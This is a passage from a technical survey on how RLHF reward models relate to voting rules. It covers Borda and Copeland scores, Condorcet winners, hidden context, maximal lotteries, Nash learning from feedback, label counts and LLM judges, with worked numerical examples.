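where the sum runs over all n responses, including i itself. The equation becomes F(u_i) = (n − 1)·s_i + 1/2. The function F is the same for every response and always increases with t, so u_i is greater than u_j exactly when s_i is greater than s_j.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the result about matching win totals to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by Ernst Zermelo, who assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true. It credits a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues with the version closest to the modern theorem. Siththaranjan and colleagues credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results on Borda scores and add the case where the comparisons come from people with different preferences.

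### Five people and three colors

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the Borda ranking goes against a majority. Two people rank three colors red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the first choice of three out of five people, so it is the Condorcet winner. But red has the highest Borda score, with 0.7 to blue's 0.6 and green's 0.2.

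Without a regularizer, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. They reproduce the win totals but none of the individual probabilities:

| Pair | Share of people | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Red over green | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Blue over green | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Red's total is 1.4 in both columns. Everyone prefers red to green, and the fit accounts for part of this by raising red's reward, which also puts red above blue. If nobody had compared anything with green, blue's reward would be about 0.41 higher than red's (ln(0.6/0.4)).

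Training on these rewards can magnify a small lead. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving away from its original behavior. Under ideal training, the model then gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(β · reward), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the three colors start equally likely, then with β = 1, red gets 51%, blue 38% and green 11%. With β = 10, red gets about 96% and blue about 4%.

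Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the example on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from the five rankings, fitted a reward model and trained the language model to name a favorite color. It answered red almost every time. When they left green out of the data, it answered blue. With this much data, the sampling error in red's lead of 0.1 is only about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain the first result.

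Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider red's win a failure. A defender of Borda could reply that nobody ranks red last, while two of the five people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues call the Borda winner a consensus choice in this sense. They also mention the standard criticism that such a rule favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

### What the theorem requires

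The theorem assumes that people compare all pairs equally often. In practice, developers usually sample responses from a language model, which writes some responses much more often than others. Halpern and colleagues cover the case where both responses are drawn independently from a distribution D. The slope for response i is then D(i) times an average over opponents drawn from D. D(i) cancels when the slope is set to zero, and the rest of the proof works as before. The rewards then rank responses by a Borda score that weights each opponent by its probability under D.

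In the color example, red comes first only if the model outputs green more than 20% of the time. Below that, blue has the higher score, although nobody's opinion has changed. For the same reason, a response that the model often generates in slightly different words counts several times as an opponent, just as near-copies do in a finite pool. Halpern and colleagues describe a corrected loss that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors.

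The reward model may not rank responses by Borda score if pairs are chosen in other ways, such as mostly comparing responses of similar quality. The fitted and observed totals still match if each pair is weighted by how often it appears, but the function F is no longer the same for all responses. A response that mostly faces strong opponents can then win a smaller share of its comparisons than a weaker one and still get a higher reward. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the choice of pairs does no harm, because the true strengths minimize the loss for every pair at once.

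Limited data can also cause errors in the ranking. Even if every pair has the same number of comparisons, the rewards rank responses by their observed win totals, which may put two responses with similar Borda scores in the wrong order. But a typical dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, and many responses appear just once. Such a response has no meaningful win total, so its reward depends mostly on what the reward model has learned from other responses.

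This learning is possible only because the reward function is restricted. A real reward model calculates all rewards from a shared set of parameters, while the theorem lets each reward vary freely. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, fitting them with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with many other losses, can rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first.

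This can happen with just two features. In the following example, 60% of people like length and 40% dislike it equally strongly. Everyone likes accuracy, but a unit of it matters only a tenth as much as a unit of length.

| Response | Length | Accuracy | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0.48 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 0.22 |

Everyone prefers A to B because A is more accurate and equally long. In every other pair, 60% prefer the longer response. The best fit gives length a weight of about 0.05 and accuracy a weight of about −0.17, so B gets a higher reward than A. The weight on length is small because only 60% prefer C to B, even though C is much longer. But 60% also prefer D to B, and D is only slightly longer. The fit can match that preference only if D's inaccuracy raises its reward. With an unrestricted reward, A would be well ahead of B,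 since their Borda scores are 0.60 and 0.27.

A large neural network is much more flexible than a model with two weights, so failures this blatant should be rarer. Halpern and colleagues cite work that extends the result to richer reward functions, and they point out that every standard voting rule respects a unanimous preference.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples are the annotator's identity, mood and instructions. If the hidden context is z and a response a is worth u(a, z), then p_ab is the probability that u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z) when z varies at random. The reward model is fitted only to these averaged probabilities.

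In one example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. The well-off users prefer responses that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 units of utility from the information, while the others lose 1 unit because it wastes their time. Including the information gives an average gain of 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so the reward model scores the response without it higher.

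With only two responses, Borda scores and majority votes always agree, so a Copeland winner would be no better here. Comparisons don't record how much each person gains, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone. For example, one response might be worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, while another is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half. Each beats a response worth 0 half the time, so the comparisons look the same even though the first has an average value of 1 and the second −1.

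In other cases, the majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair, but the reward model gives the highest reward to a different response. For example, suppose 60% of people value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value response b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values response c at 2. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. Response a beats each of the others with probability 0.6, and b beats c with probability 0.9. But b gets the highest reward because its Borda score is 0.65, compared with 0.60 for a.

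Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a response's Borda score is its average percentile in people's own rankings, if each response also counts as tied with itself. Someone who ranks a response first contributes a percentile near 100, whether they value it enormously or barely prefer it to the alternatives. This limits the influence of extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students but could also protect a population from a few fanatics. They also give conditions under which Borda scores and average values produce the same ranking. Roughly, hidden context has to act like random noise that is independent across responses and has the same spread for each.

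They tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset of chatbot responses in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The prompts partly revealed which criterion applied, so they had a language model relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The rate was 52% with training on helpfulness labels alone, 4% with harmlessness labels alone and 25% with the mixture.

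Their remedy is to predict a range of possible rewards for each response and judge it by the low end of the range. The better of two versions reduced the rate for the mixed data from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. These results show that mixing criteria matters, but the relabeling exaggerated the conflict in the original data.

### Annotators who misreport

Under a Borda rule, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by answering dishonestly. In the color example, when each of the five people compares each pair once, red has 7 wins, blue has 6 and green has 2. Suppose two of the three people who prefer blue falsely say that they prefer green to red. Red falls to 5 wins and green rises to 4, so blue wins with 6.

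The original rankings could themselves be the result of a lie. If the two people who put red first really ranked the colors red, blue, green, honest answers would give blue 8 wins and red 7. By claiming to prefer green to blue, they reduce blue's total to 6, so red comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport. A paid annotator who sees a few random pairs out of many thousands has little to gain from misreporting. It is more of a concern when the comparisons come from users with a stake in the outcome or from an organized group. Switching to another rule wouldn't remove the problem entirely. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that always picks one winner from three or more possible winners can be manipulated in some situations, unless it makes one voter a dictator.

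### When the rewards do respect majorities

If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the rewards recover the true strengths, and the Borda, Copeland and Condorcet winners are the same response. But the model can fail for a mixed population even if each person's choices follow it, because an average of Bradley–Terry models with different strengths usually isn't a Bradley–Terry model. Such a population can still produce results like the one with the colors.

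*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reports another defense, from Xiao and colleagues (2025), who showed that RLHF respects majorities and picks the Condorcet winner if a single evaluator labels each pair. With one label per pair, every observed win rate is 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score in the data is its number of wins divided by n − 1, and the observed Borda and Copeland rankings are identical.

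The majorities are then the labels themselves, which can differ from the population's majorities. In the color example, suppose a randomly chosen person labels each pair. Red wins both its comparisons with probability 0.4, and blue wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. Blue, the population's Condorcet winner, is therefore less likely than red to come first.

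Developers can fix this by collecting several labels for each pair and keeping only the majority choice. With 101 labels per pair, blue would win both of its comparisons about 96% of the time. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects take majority votes before fitting, usually because they regard disagreement as noise. In the idealized setting, majority voting changes the target from the Borda winner to the Copeland winner, which can change which response the language model learns to prefer.

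### How often preferences form cycles

A reward function always puts options in a consistent order, so it can't match every majority if the majorities form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that if there are no ties and no cycle, some reward function ranks the majority's choice higher in every pair. Fitting with the Bradley–Terry loss may still produce a reward function that disagrees with a majority, as it does in the colors example, which has no cycle.

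Three responses can be ranked in six ways. In the paper, the share of people with each ranking was drawn uniformly at random, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. If at least three people each rank n responses in a random order, the probability that there is no cycle falls exponentially as n grows. The probability that there is a Condorcet winner falls more slowly, roughly like 1/√n with three people and at a rate approaching 1/n with a large odd number of people.

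The same growth rates hold if some responses tend to rank higher than others, as long as the ratio between their weights stays bounded. This is a strong assumption, because it implies that the probability that a given person puts any particular response first goes to zero as n grows. It can fail for a math question with only one right response, which nearly everyone may put first however many wrong ones there are. The theorems are about simulated rankings, so we can't infer from them how often cycles arise in real comparisons of chatbot responses.

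A reward model may also fail to detect a cycle. Dong and colleagues consider three responses in a cycle, each beating the next with probability 2/3. To match one of these probabilities, the winner's reward has to be ln 2 higher than the loser's. Matching all three would require the reward to drop by 3·ln 2 around the cycle, but the total drop has to be zero because the cycle ends at the response where it started. If the reward model's features don't distinguish two of the responses, it has to give them the same reward, and it can't detect the cycle.

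More detailed features therefore reduce one kind of error but increase another. Dong and colleagues measured both on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot responses. As they added features, the reward models lost less information about the responses, but the preferences became harder to fit with any single reward. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

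### Win rate against a reference model

One alternative to fitting rewards is to train the language model directly to win comparisons. Azar and colleagues (2023) proposed maximizing the probability that its responses beat those of a fixed reference model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original behavior. If the reference model writes response k with probability μ_k, response i has the value

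Σ_k μ_k · p_ik

This is again a Borda score, with opponents drawn from the reference model. The method therefore ranks responses in the same order as an unrestricted reward model fitted to pairs from the reference model. Red still ranks above blue if the reference model answers green more than 20% of the time.

Win rates have the advantage of never exceeding 1. A response that wins every comparison in the data can get a huge Bradley–Terry reward, which may overwhelm the penalty for changing the language model. But its win rate is at most 0.01 higher than that of a response that wins 99% of the time.

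### Maximal lotteries and Nash equilibria

A language model can respect majorities even when there are cycles if it draws its answer at random from the von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over options that no option beats more than half the time. Social choice theorists call this distribution a maximal lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, such as blue in the color example, it gets all the probability. In a cycle, the probability is divided among several options.

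The shares depend on the margins. In the earlier example with 100 voters, 52 prefer A to B, 64 prefer B to C and 55 prefer C to A. The maximal lottery picks A about 67% of the time, B 24% and C 10%. With these shares, the lottery has an even chance against each candidate. B is the Borda winner but gets a smaller share than A because its large margin over C doesn't make up for losing to A.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Instead of a reward model, developers fit a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one a person would prefer. They train the language model to win as many comparisons as possible against an opponent, often earlier versions of itself. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can improve its chances of winning by changing its responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for moving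 away from the original model, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

In the experiments with colors, a method of this type answered blue almost every time, with or without green in the data. When the simulated preferences formed a symmetric cycle, it named each color about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary color. These tests confirm the theory, but they used three one-word answers, so they don't show how well the method would handle long responses.

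*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* presents this randomness as a way to preserve minority preferences. It also proves that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. So if 51% of people prefer one response to all others, the language model will always give that response, and the other 49% have no influence. Mixing therefore depends more on cycles among majority preferences than on the size of minorities. The lottery is also as sensitive to near ties as the Copeland rule.

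*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), whose results Halpern and colleagues summarize, gives a stronger argument for maximal lotteries. Suppose each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on η times the difference in value. With a larger η, people more reliably pick the response they value more. A method's distortion is the highest average value any choice of responses could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons.

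For the Borda winner, the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². For a maximal lottery, it is at most about η/2 when η is large, and no method that gets one comparison from each person can do better. More reliable choices make the worst case worse because, if people almost always pick the response they value slightly more, their choices are almost no evidence of how much more they value it. These are worst cases over all populations, so the Borda winner can still have a higher average value than a maximal lottery in a particular population.

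### A loss for Copeland winners

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep the single reward but replace the Bradley–Terry loss with one meant to imitate the Copeland rule. For a comparison that i wins against j, with d = u_i − u_j, their soft Copeland loss is

−tanh(β·(σ(d/τ) − 1/2)) + (λ/2)·d²

The first term levels off once i's reward is clearly above j's, so a decisive win counts little more than a narrow one. The numbers β and τ control how sharply it levels off. The second term keeps the rewards finite.

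An and colleagues prove that for a single pair, this loss gives the higher reward to the response that the majority prefers. The Bradley–Terry loss does too, and can conflict with majorities only when there are three or more responses. Their theorem about Copeland scores shows that a smoothed score approaches the number of responses with lower fitted rewards minus the number with higher ones. The fitted rewards needn't agree with the majorities in the data, so the theorem doesn't show that the loss ranks responses by their Copeland scores in the data.

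With many pairs, the loss approximates a different rule, Kemeny's, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices. This is because, as the smoothing and the penalty on large rewards vanish, each pair ranked against the majority adds to the loss in proportion to the majority's margin. Kemeny's rule puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one, but it can disagree with the Copeland rule when there are cycles.

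For example, suppose there are four options. Option 1 beats options 2 and 3 with probability 0.7 each, option 2 beats options 3 and 4 with probability 0.6 each, option 3 beats option 4 with probability 0.6, and option 4 beats option 1 with probability 0.9. Options 1 and 2 are the Copeland winners, with two wins each. Kemeny's method puts option 4 first, although it beats only option 1, because the order 4, 1, 2, 3 contradicts only the two narrow majorities against option 4.

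A strong penalty on large rewards keeps the differences between them so small that the first term is almost a straight line. The rewards are then proportional to the Borda scores, apart from a constant. So the soft Copeland loss can produce Borda's ranking or Kemeny's, depending on its settings, but neither extreme gives the Copeland ranking in general.

An and colleagues tested the loss on simulated preferences among five to nine options. It found the Copeland winner reliably when majorities were stable and less reliably near ties, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss often missed the Copeland winner. These tests support using the loss to find Condorcet winners, but are too small to show how it would work in a full-sized reward model.

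Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting leads to Copeland scores more directly, but it requires several labels per pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest instead estimating the probabilities p_ij first and choosing the voting rule afterward. Developers could then switch between the Borda and Copeland rules without collecting new comparisons or fitting a new model.

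## How many human labels does this imply, and can they be chosen better?

Suppose a language model has written ten responses to one prompt, and a developer wants to find the one with the highest Borda score. If the best response beats each of the others with probability 0.59 and the others are evenly matched with each other, its score is 0.59 and theirs are 0.49, so each of the nine Borda gaps Δ is 0.1. The sum of 1/Δ² is then 9 · 100 = 900. Multiplying by ln(1/δ) with δ = 0.05 gives about 2,700 labels, ignoring constant factors.

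One simple method collects 118 labels on each of the 45 pairs and compares the responses' shares of wins. By Hoeffding's inequality, these 5,310 labels keep the chance of error below 5%, provided the developer knows the size of the gaps in advance. By the argument behind the Borda lower bound, any method that is reliable on every matrix needs at least about 460 labels on this one.

All of these labels are for a single prompt. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier project to align GPT-3 that had 40 labelers and more than 100,000 labeled examples. At 5,300 labels per prompt, 100,000 labels would cover about 19 prompts. Even with a method that needed only 460 per prompt, they would cover about 220.

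### How many labels a prompt gets

Many published datasets have one label per comparison. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces a set of 6,858 comparisons, in each of which a user asks two hidden models to build a website and casts one vote for the better result. The whole dataset contains little more than the simple method would need for one prompt with ten responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on one dataset in which three to five people rated each item and another in which most comparisons have a single labeler.

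*HPSv3* (2025), which covers preferences between images, is at the high end, with 9 to 19 people judging each pair in its main dataset. By the rule for a single pair, 19 labels identify the majority's choice with 95% confidence only if at least 78% of people prefer it, and nine labels only if at least about 91% do. The developers kept only pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes close pairs, so an image's remaining opponents are no longer a random sample and its share of wins may differ from its Borda score.

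Some datasets contain fewer independent opinions than comparisons. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) use PRISM, a dataset in which one person scores several responses at each turn of a conversation, and they turn every difference in scores into a comparison. Four responses with different scores give six comparisons, all from the same person. To keep prolific raters from dominating, they divide each rater's weight by the number of comparisons that rater supplied.

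They also chose whose labels to use, selecting a panel of 145 PRISM raters that roughly matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They trained one language model on the panel's comparisons and another on everyone's, then compared how well the models followed 75 principles that a representative US panel had drawn up. The model trained on the 145-person panel ranked higher under all six ranking methods, including Borda and Copeland. Extra labels from an unrepresentative pool only give a more precise estimate of that pool's preferences.

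### Sharing information across prompts

Training on one label per prompt can work only if labels for one prompt also help with others. The worst-case bounds exclude this possibility because they allow any preference matrix for each prompt. Their proof raises the score of one response for one prompt and leaves every other prompt unchanged, so labels for the other prompts can't help detect the change.

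Suppose instead that every prompt has one correct and one incorrect response, and that people prefer the correct one with probability 0.59. Then 185 labels, each on a different prompt, are enough to establish that people usually prefer the correct response. This result also applies to all unlabeled prompts of this kind. It could be wrong for prompts where people care about something other than correctness, such as requests for jokes.

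Mehta and colleagues build a method on this idea. They extend the Borda score to a contextual Borda function, which depends on both the prompt x and the response a:

b(x, a) = the probability that a beats a uniformly random response to x

They assume that each response has a reward r(x, a), and that the difference between two responses' rewards determines the probability that one beats the other, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The response with the highest reward then also has the highest b(x, a).

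The learner estimates b by kernel ridge regression. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two prompt–response pairs are. The regression looks for a function that fits the duel results closely, with a penalty for varying too sharply between similar pairs. It also gives each estimate a margin of error, which is wide where the learner has seen few similar duels. After some random duels to start with, the learner repeats three steps:

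1. For each prompt, find the highest upper limit and the highest lower limit on b among its responses. Choose the prompt where these two numbers are furthest apart.
2. At that prompt, choose the response with the highest upper limit.
3. Duel it against a uniformly random response and update the estimates.

Suppose the highest upper and lower limits are 0.80 and 0.70 for one prompt, and 0.75 and 0.45 for another. The learner chooses the second prompt, because the best response there could score up to 0.30 above the highest lower limit, compared with 0.10 for the first. Because the opponent is random, each result is an unbiased observation of b, as in the Borda reduction. At the end, the learner selects for each prompt the response that had the highest lower limit in any round.

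### What the method guarantees

Mehta and colleagues prove that after T duels, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward of the named response is close to the best available reward at every prompt. The shortfall is at most of order

(L/√T) · (B + Φ_T · √log(1/δ))

Here B limits how sharply r and b can vary, and a difference in reward is at most L times the corresponding Borda gap. Φ_T, the maximum information gain, measures how much T observations could reveal about the unknown function. It grows slowly when the function is simple.

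The proof first converts the shortfall in reward into a shortfall in Borda score, which introduces L. At any prompt, the Borda shortfall is at most the distance between the highest upper limit and the highest lower limit. The learner always chooses the prompt where this distance is largest, so the distance there bounds the shortfall at every prompt. The average distance over T rounds shrinks roughly like Φ_T/√T, and in at least one round the distance is no larger than the average.

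The steps after the conversion use only the Borda function, so they would limit the shortfall in Borda score even for preferences with cycles, as long as b varied smoothly enough.

If b is a weighted sum of d known features, Φ_T is of order d·log T. Reducing the shortfall to ε then takes on the order of d²/ε² duels, ignoring L and logarithms, regardless of the number of prompts. With ten features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 duels, ignoring constant factors. The simple method needs about as many for two prompts, but ε here is a difference in reward, which it isn't in the simple method.

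For more flexible functions, the guarantee can be too loose to be useful. With the commonly used squared-exponential kernel, Φ_T is of order (log T)^(d+1). For d = 10 and a million duels, dividing this by √T gives about 3.5 billion, which is too large to constrain rewards of ordinary size. L can also be large, and the number of duels grows with L². If rewards in the Bradley–Terry model differ by up to 5, the proof requires an L of about 150, because the win probability hardly changes once one response is much better than the other.

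### The experiments

Mehta and colleagues first tested the method under conditions close to those the theory assumes. They drew ten random smooth reward functions, with one number describing the prompt and one the response, and simulated duels with the Bradley–Terry model. Each run began with 25 random duels and continued to 500. They compared the full method with random sampling and with a version that chose prompts at random but still chose responses optimistically. The full method had the lowest regret at both the median prompt and the worst one. The comparison with the random-prompt version is more informative because it isolates the benefit of choosing prompts.

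The version for language models departs from the theory in several ways, none of which the theorem covers. A uniformly random string of text would lose to almost any real response, so the opponents come from the model as it was before preference training. The score is then a Borda score weighted by how often that model writes each response. In place of kernel regression, Mehta and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. They estimate uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its predictions change. They also choose prompts in batches, keeping the 32 most uncertain of every 96.

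Mehta and colleagues tested this version on eight combinations of four datasets and three language models (GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B). GPT-4o-mini supplied the training labels, and GPT-4o judged the final responses against those of the original model, with each pair shown in both orders. They say their methods can improve performance by more than 13% over the baselines when labels are limited, but call the results somewhat noisy because they could run each experiment only a few times.

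On *Jeopardy!* questions, neither method improved the win rate much. The active method learned to abstain more often when its answer would have been wrong, although it still abstained rarely. In a separate check on 20,560 of these questions, the uncertainty estimates were highest for incorrect answers, so they carry some information. But no people took part in these experiments, so the results don't show how many human labels the active method would save.

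### When a comparison changes what comes next

In a conversation, the responses a user compares can affect the next question. For such sequences, Tsuchiya and colleagues give each option a separate Borda score in each situation. The learner knows how the chosen pair affects the next situation but has to learn the scores, which may change from one sequence to the next.

At each step, with a small probability ρ, the learner compares a uniformly random pair, and otherwise it follows its current plan. One random comparison gives an unbiased estimate for every option in that situation. The estimate is n for the option drawn first if it wins, and 0 for all the others. The learner can't draw the plan's two options independently, as Dueling-EXP3 does, because the next situation depends on the pair. Suppose the plan shows option 1 against itself half the time and option 2 against itself the other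 half. Independent draws would show option 1 first and option 2 second a quarter of the time, which might lead to a situation the plan avoids.

The learner also has to correct for how rarely it reaches some situations by dividing by the probability of reaching them, which makes its estimates for rare situations very noisy. Tsuchiya and colleagues plan the random comparisons together with everything else, so that rare situations get little weight in the total regret, which cancels the extra noise.

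This achieves the lowest possible regret up to logarithmic factors, which is the (H³Sn)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) given earlier for T sequences of H steps with S situations and n options. With 8 steps, 100 situations and 10 options, a million sequences require eight million comparisons and give an average regret of about 0.8 per sequence, or 0.1 per step, ignoring constant factors. Reducing the average to a tenth would take a thousand times as many comparisons, because average regret is proportional to 1/T^(1/3).

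This method must solve a large optimization problem before every sequence. A second method updates each situation with a simple formula, but its bound is larger by a factor of H^(1/3)·n^(2/3). In the example, where the worst possible regret is 8 per sequence, its bound would be about 7.4. If the learner also has to discover how situations follow one another, both bounds gain terms that matter less as T grows.

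These bounds treat every situation as separate, just as the earlier bounds treat every prompt as separate. Real conversations rarely reach exactly the same point twice, so a chatbot would have to share information between situations. Tsuchiya and colleagues leave such extensions to future work.

### Letting a model judge

Developers can avoid most of the labeling cost by having a model judge the duels. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an image generator this way, and *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to plan trips and write research reports. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses duels to choose instructions for a language model.

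| | Options | Score | Number of comparisons | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 8 images for one prompt | Win rate within the group | 28 per group | A reward model for image pairs |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 or 16 attempts at one task | Rank in a knockout tournament | 14 or 30 per group | Qwen3-Max |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 instructions | Copeland score | 50 per round for 30 rounds | Llama-3.3-70B |

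A similar approach works after training. *Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) has a model compare several answers to a question, and one version of the method uses a Borda score to choose among them.

### Win rates as rewards

Wang and colleagues modify a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of outputs, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a reward model gives eight similar images scores between 0.80 and 0.81, the division makes these tiny differences large. In their experiments, training on such scores made images steadily darker or oversaturated while the scores kept rising.

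They replace the scores with win rates. The judge compares all 28 pairs in a group, and each image's reward is the fraction of the other seven that it beats. With one verdict per pair, this fraction is both the image's Borda score in the data and its Copeland score divided by 7. The other images come from the same generator, so the win rate also estimates a Borda score against the generator's typical output.

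With only seven comparisons, randomness in the verdicts can give an image's win rate a standard error of up to 0.19. This is far too imprecise to find a winner when Borda gaps are 0.1, but training doesn't require finding a winner for each prompt, and its many small updates average out much of the noise.

Win rates don't remove the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, no matter how much the images differ. The case for win rates is that a judge is more likely to order two similar images correctly than to give each an accurate score.

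The generator trained on win rates scored 69.5 on a test of how well images follow their prompts, compared with 63.6 for the one trained on a reward model's scores. Most of that gain came from the new judge rather than the switch to win rates. When Wang and colleagues converted the original reward model's scores into win rates, the test score rose only to 64.3, although the images drifted much less toward being dark.

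Reversing 10% of the verdicts at random lowered the result from 69.5 to 67.9. The loss was small because random reversals change a Borda score (an average win rate) of w to 0.1 + 0.8w on average, which shrinks every gap by a fifth but keeps the order. A judge that consistently favored one style could change the order.

Comparing every pair becomes burdensome when groups are larger or outputs are long. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a seeded knockout tournament, which needs 30 comparisons for 16 attempts instead of 120. They generate one attempt by always taking the most likely next word, compare the other 15 with it, and use the results to seed the tournament so that strong attempts don't meet early. Each attempt's reward depends on how far it gets. As in any knockout, an attempt that the judge prefers to every other comes first. If there is no such attempt, the winner can depend on the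 seeding.

With groups of eight, a model trained on the seeded tournament won 32.5% of its comparisons against reference answers on travel tasks, and a model trained on judgments of every pair won 32.9%. A model trained on a double-elimination tournament with random seeding, which used about as many comparisons as the seeded one, won 30.2%. The test had 250 tasks, so each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is too large to rank the three designs. The seeded tournament is still worthwhile because it used half as many comparisons as judging every pair.

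Larger groups raised the win rate further, to 41.8% with 16 attempts per group, compared with about 17% for training on scores for single answers. One of the two models that judged the test had also judged the training, which may have favored the tournament method. In a separate check, the model judges agreed with people 73.9% of the time.

### Choosing instructions by duels

Wu and colleagues search for the instruction that gets the best answers from a language model. In each duel, the model answers the same inputs under two instructions, and the judge picks the better outputs. They choose pairs with Double Thompson Sampling, which works much like Copeland Confidence Bound but picks the candidate and its challenger using win probabilities drawn at random from those plausible given the results so far. In some experiments, the learner also replaced the weakest instructions with variations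 on the current leader.

The limit of 1,500 duels allows little more than one duel for each of the 1,225 pairs among 50 instructions, so the method can't establish the Copeland winner with high confidence unless most pairs are very uneven. Choosing pairs well still took fewer duels than choosing them at random. On three of four question-answering tasks, the instruction found after 5 rounds scored about as well as the one found after 15 rounds of random duels, or slightly better. After 15 rounds, the advantage over random duels was only 0.04 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale.

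Wu and colleagues suggest that many instructions are nearly tied, and that the best one is better described as the one with the most wins overall than as a clear Condorcet winner. That would favor the Borda score as the target, since near ties affect it less. But they selected the leader by Copeland score for every method in this comparison, so they didn't test the idea.

The judge's accuracy mattered a great deal. When two instructions led to different answers on a set of geometry problems, Llama-3.3-70B picked the correct answer only 59% of the time, compared with 87% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. If the errors are random, Llama needs about 17 times as many comparisons for the same confidence, because its margin over chance is 9 percentage points instead of 37. In a test with 20 instructions, using a judge that always favored the more accurate instruction identified the best one by round 4. With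 Llama as the judge, the chosen instruction stayed between sixth and eighth place.

Researchers can use human labels to check the judge. Wu and colleagues asked ten people to compare 20 pairs of outputs to which Llama had given different scores, and on average 87% of them agreed with Llama. Twenty pairs are too few for a precise estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 labels on randomly chosen pairs are enough to measure a judge's agreement with people to within 5 percentage points, however many prompts or options there are. But a high agreement rate doesn't rule out errors that favor particular options. If the judge wrongly decides 5% of the Borda winner's comparisons against it and 5% of a rival's comparisons in the rival's favor, a Borda gap of 0.1 between them disappears.
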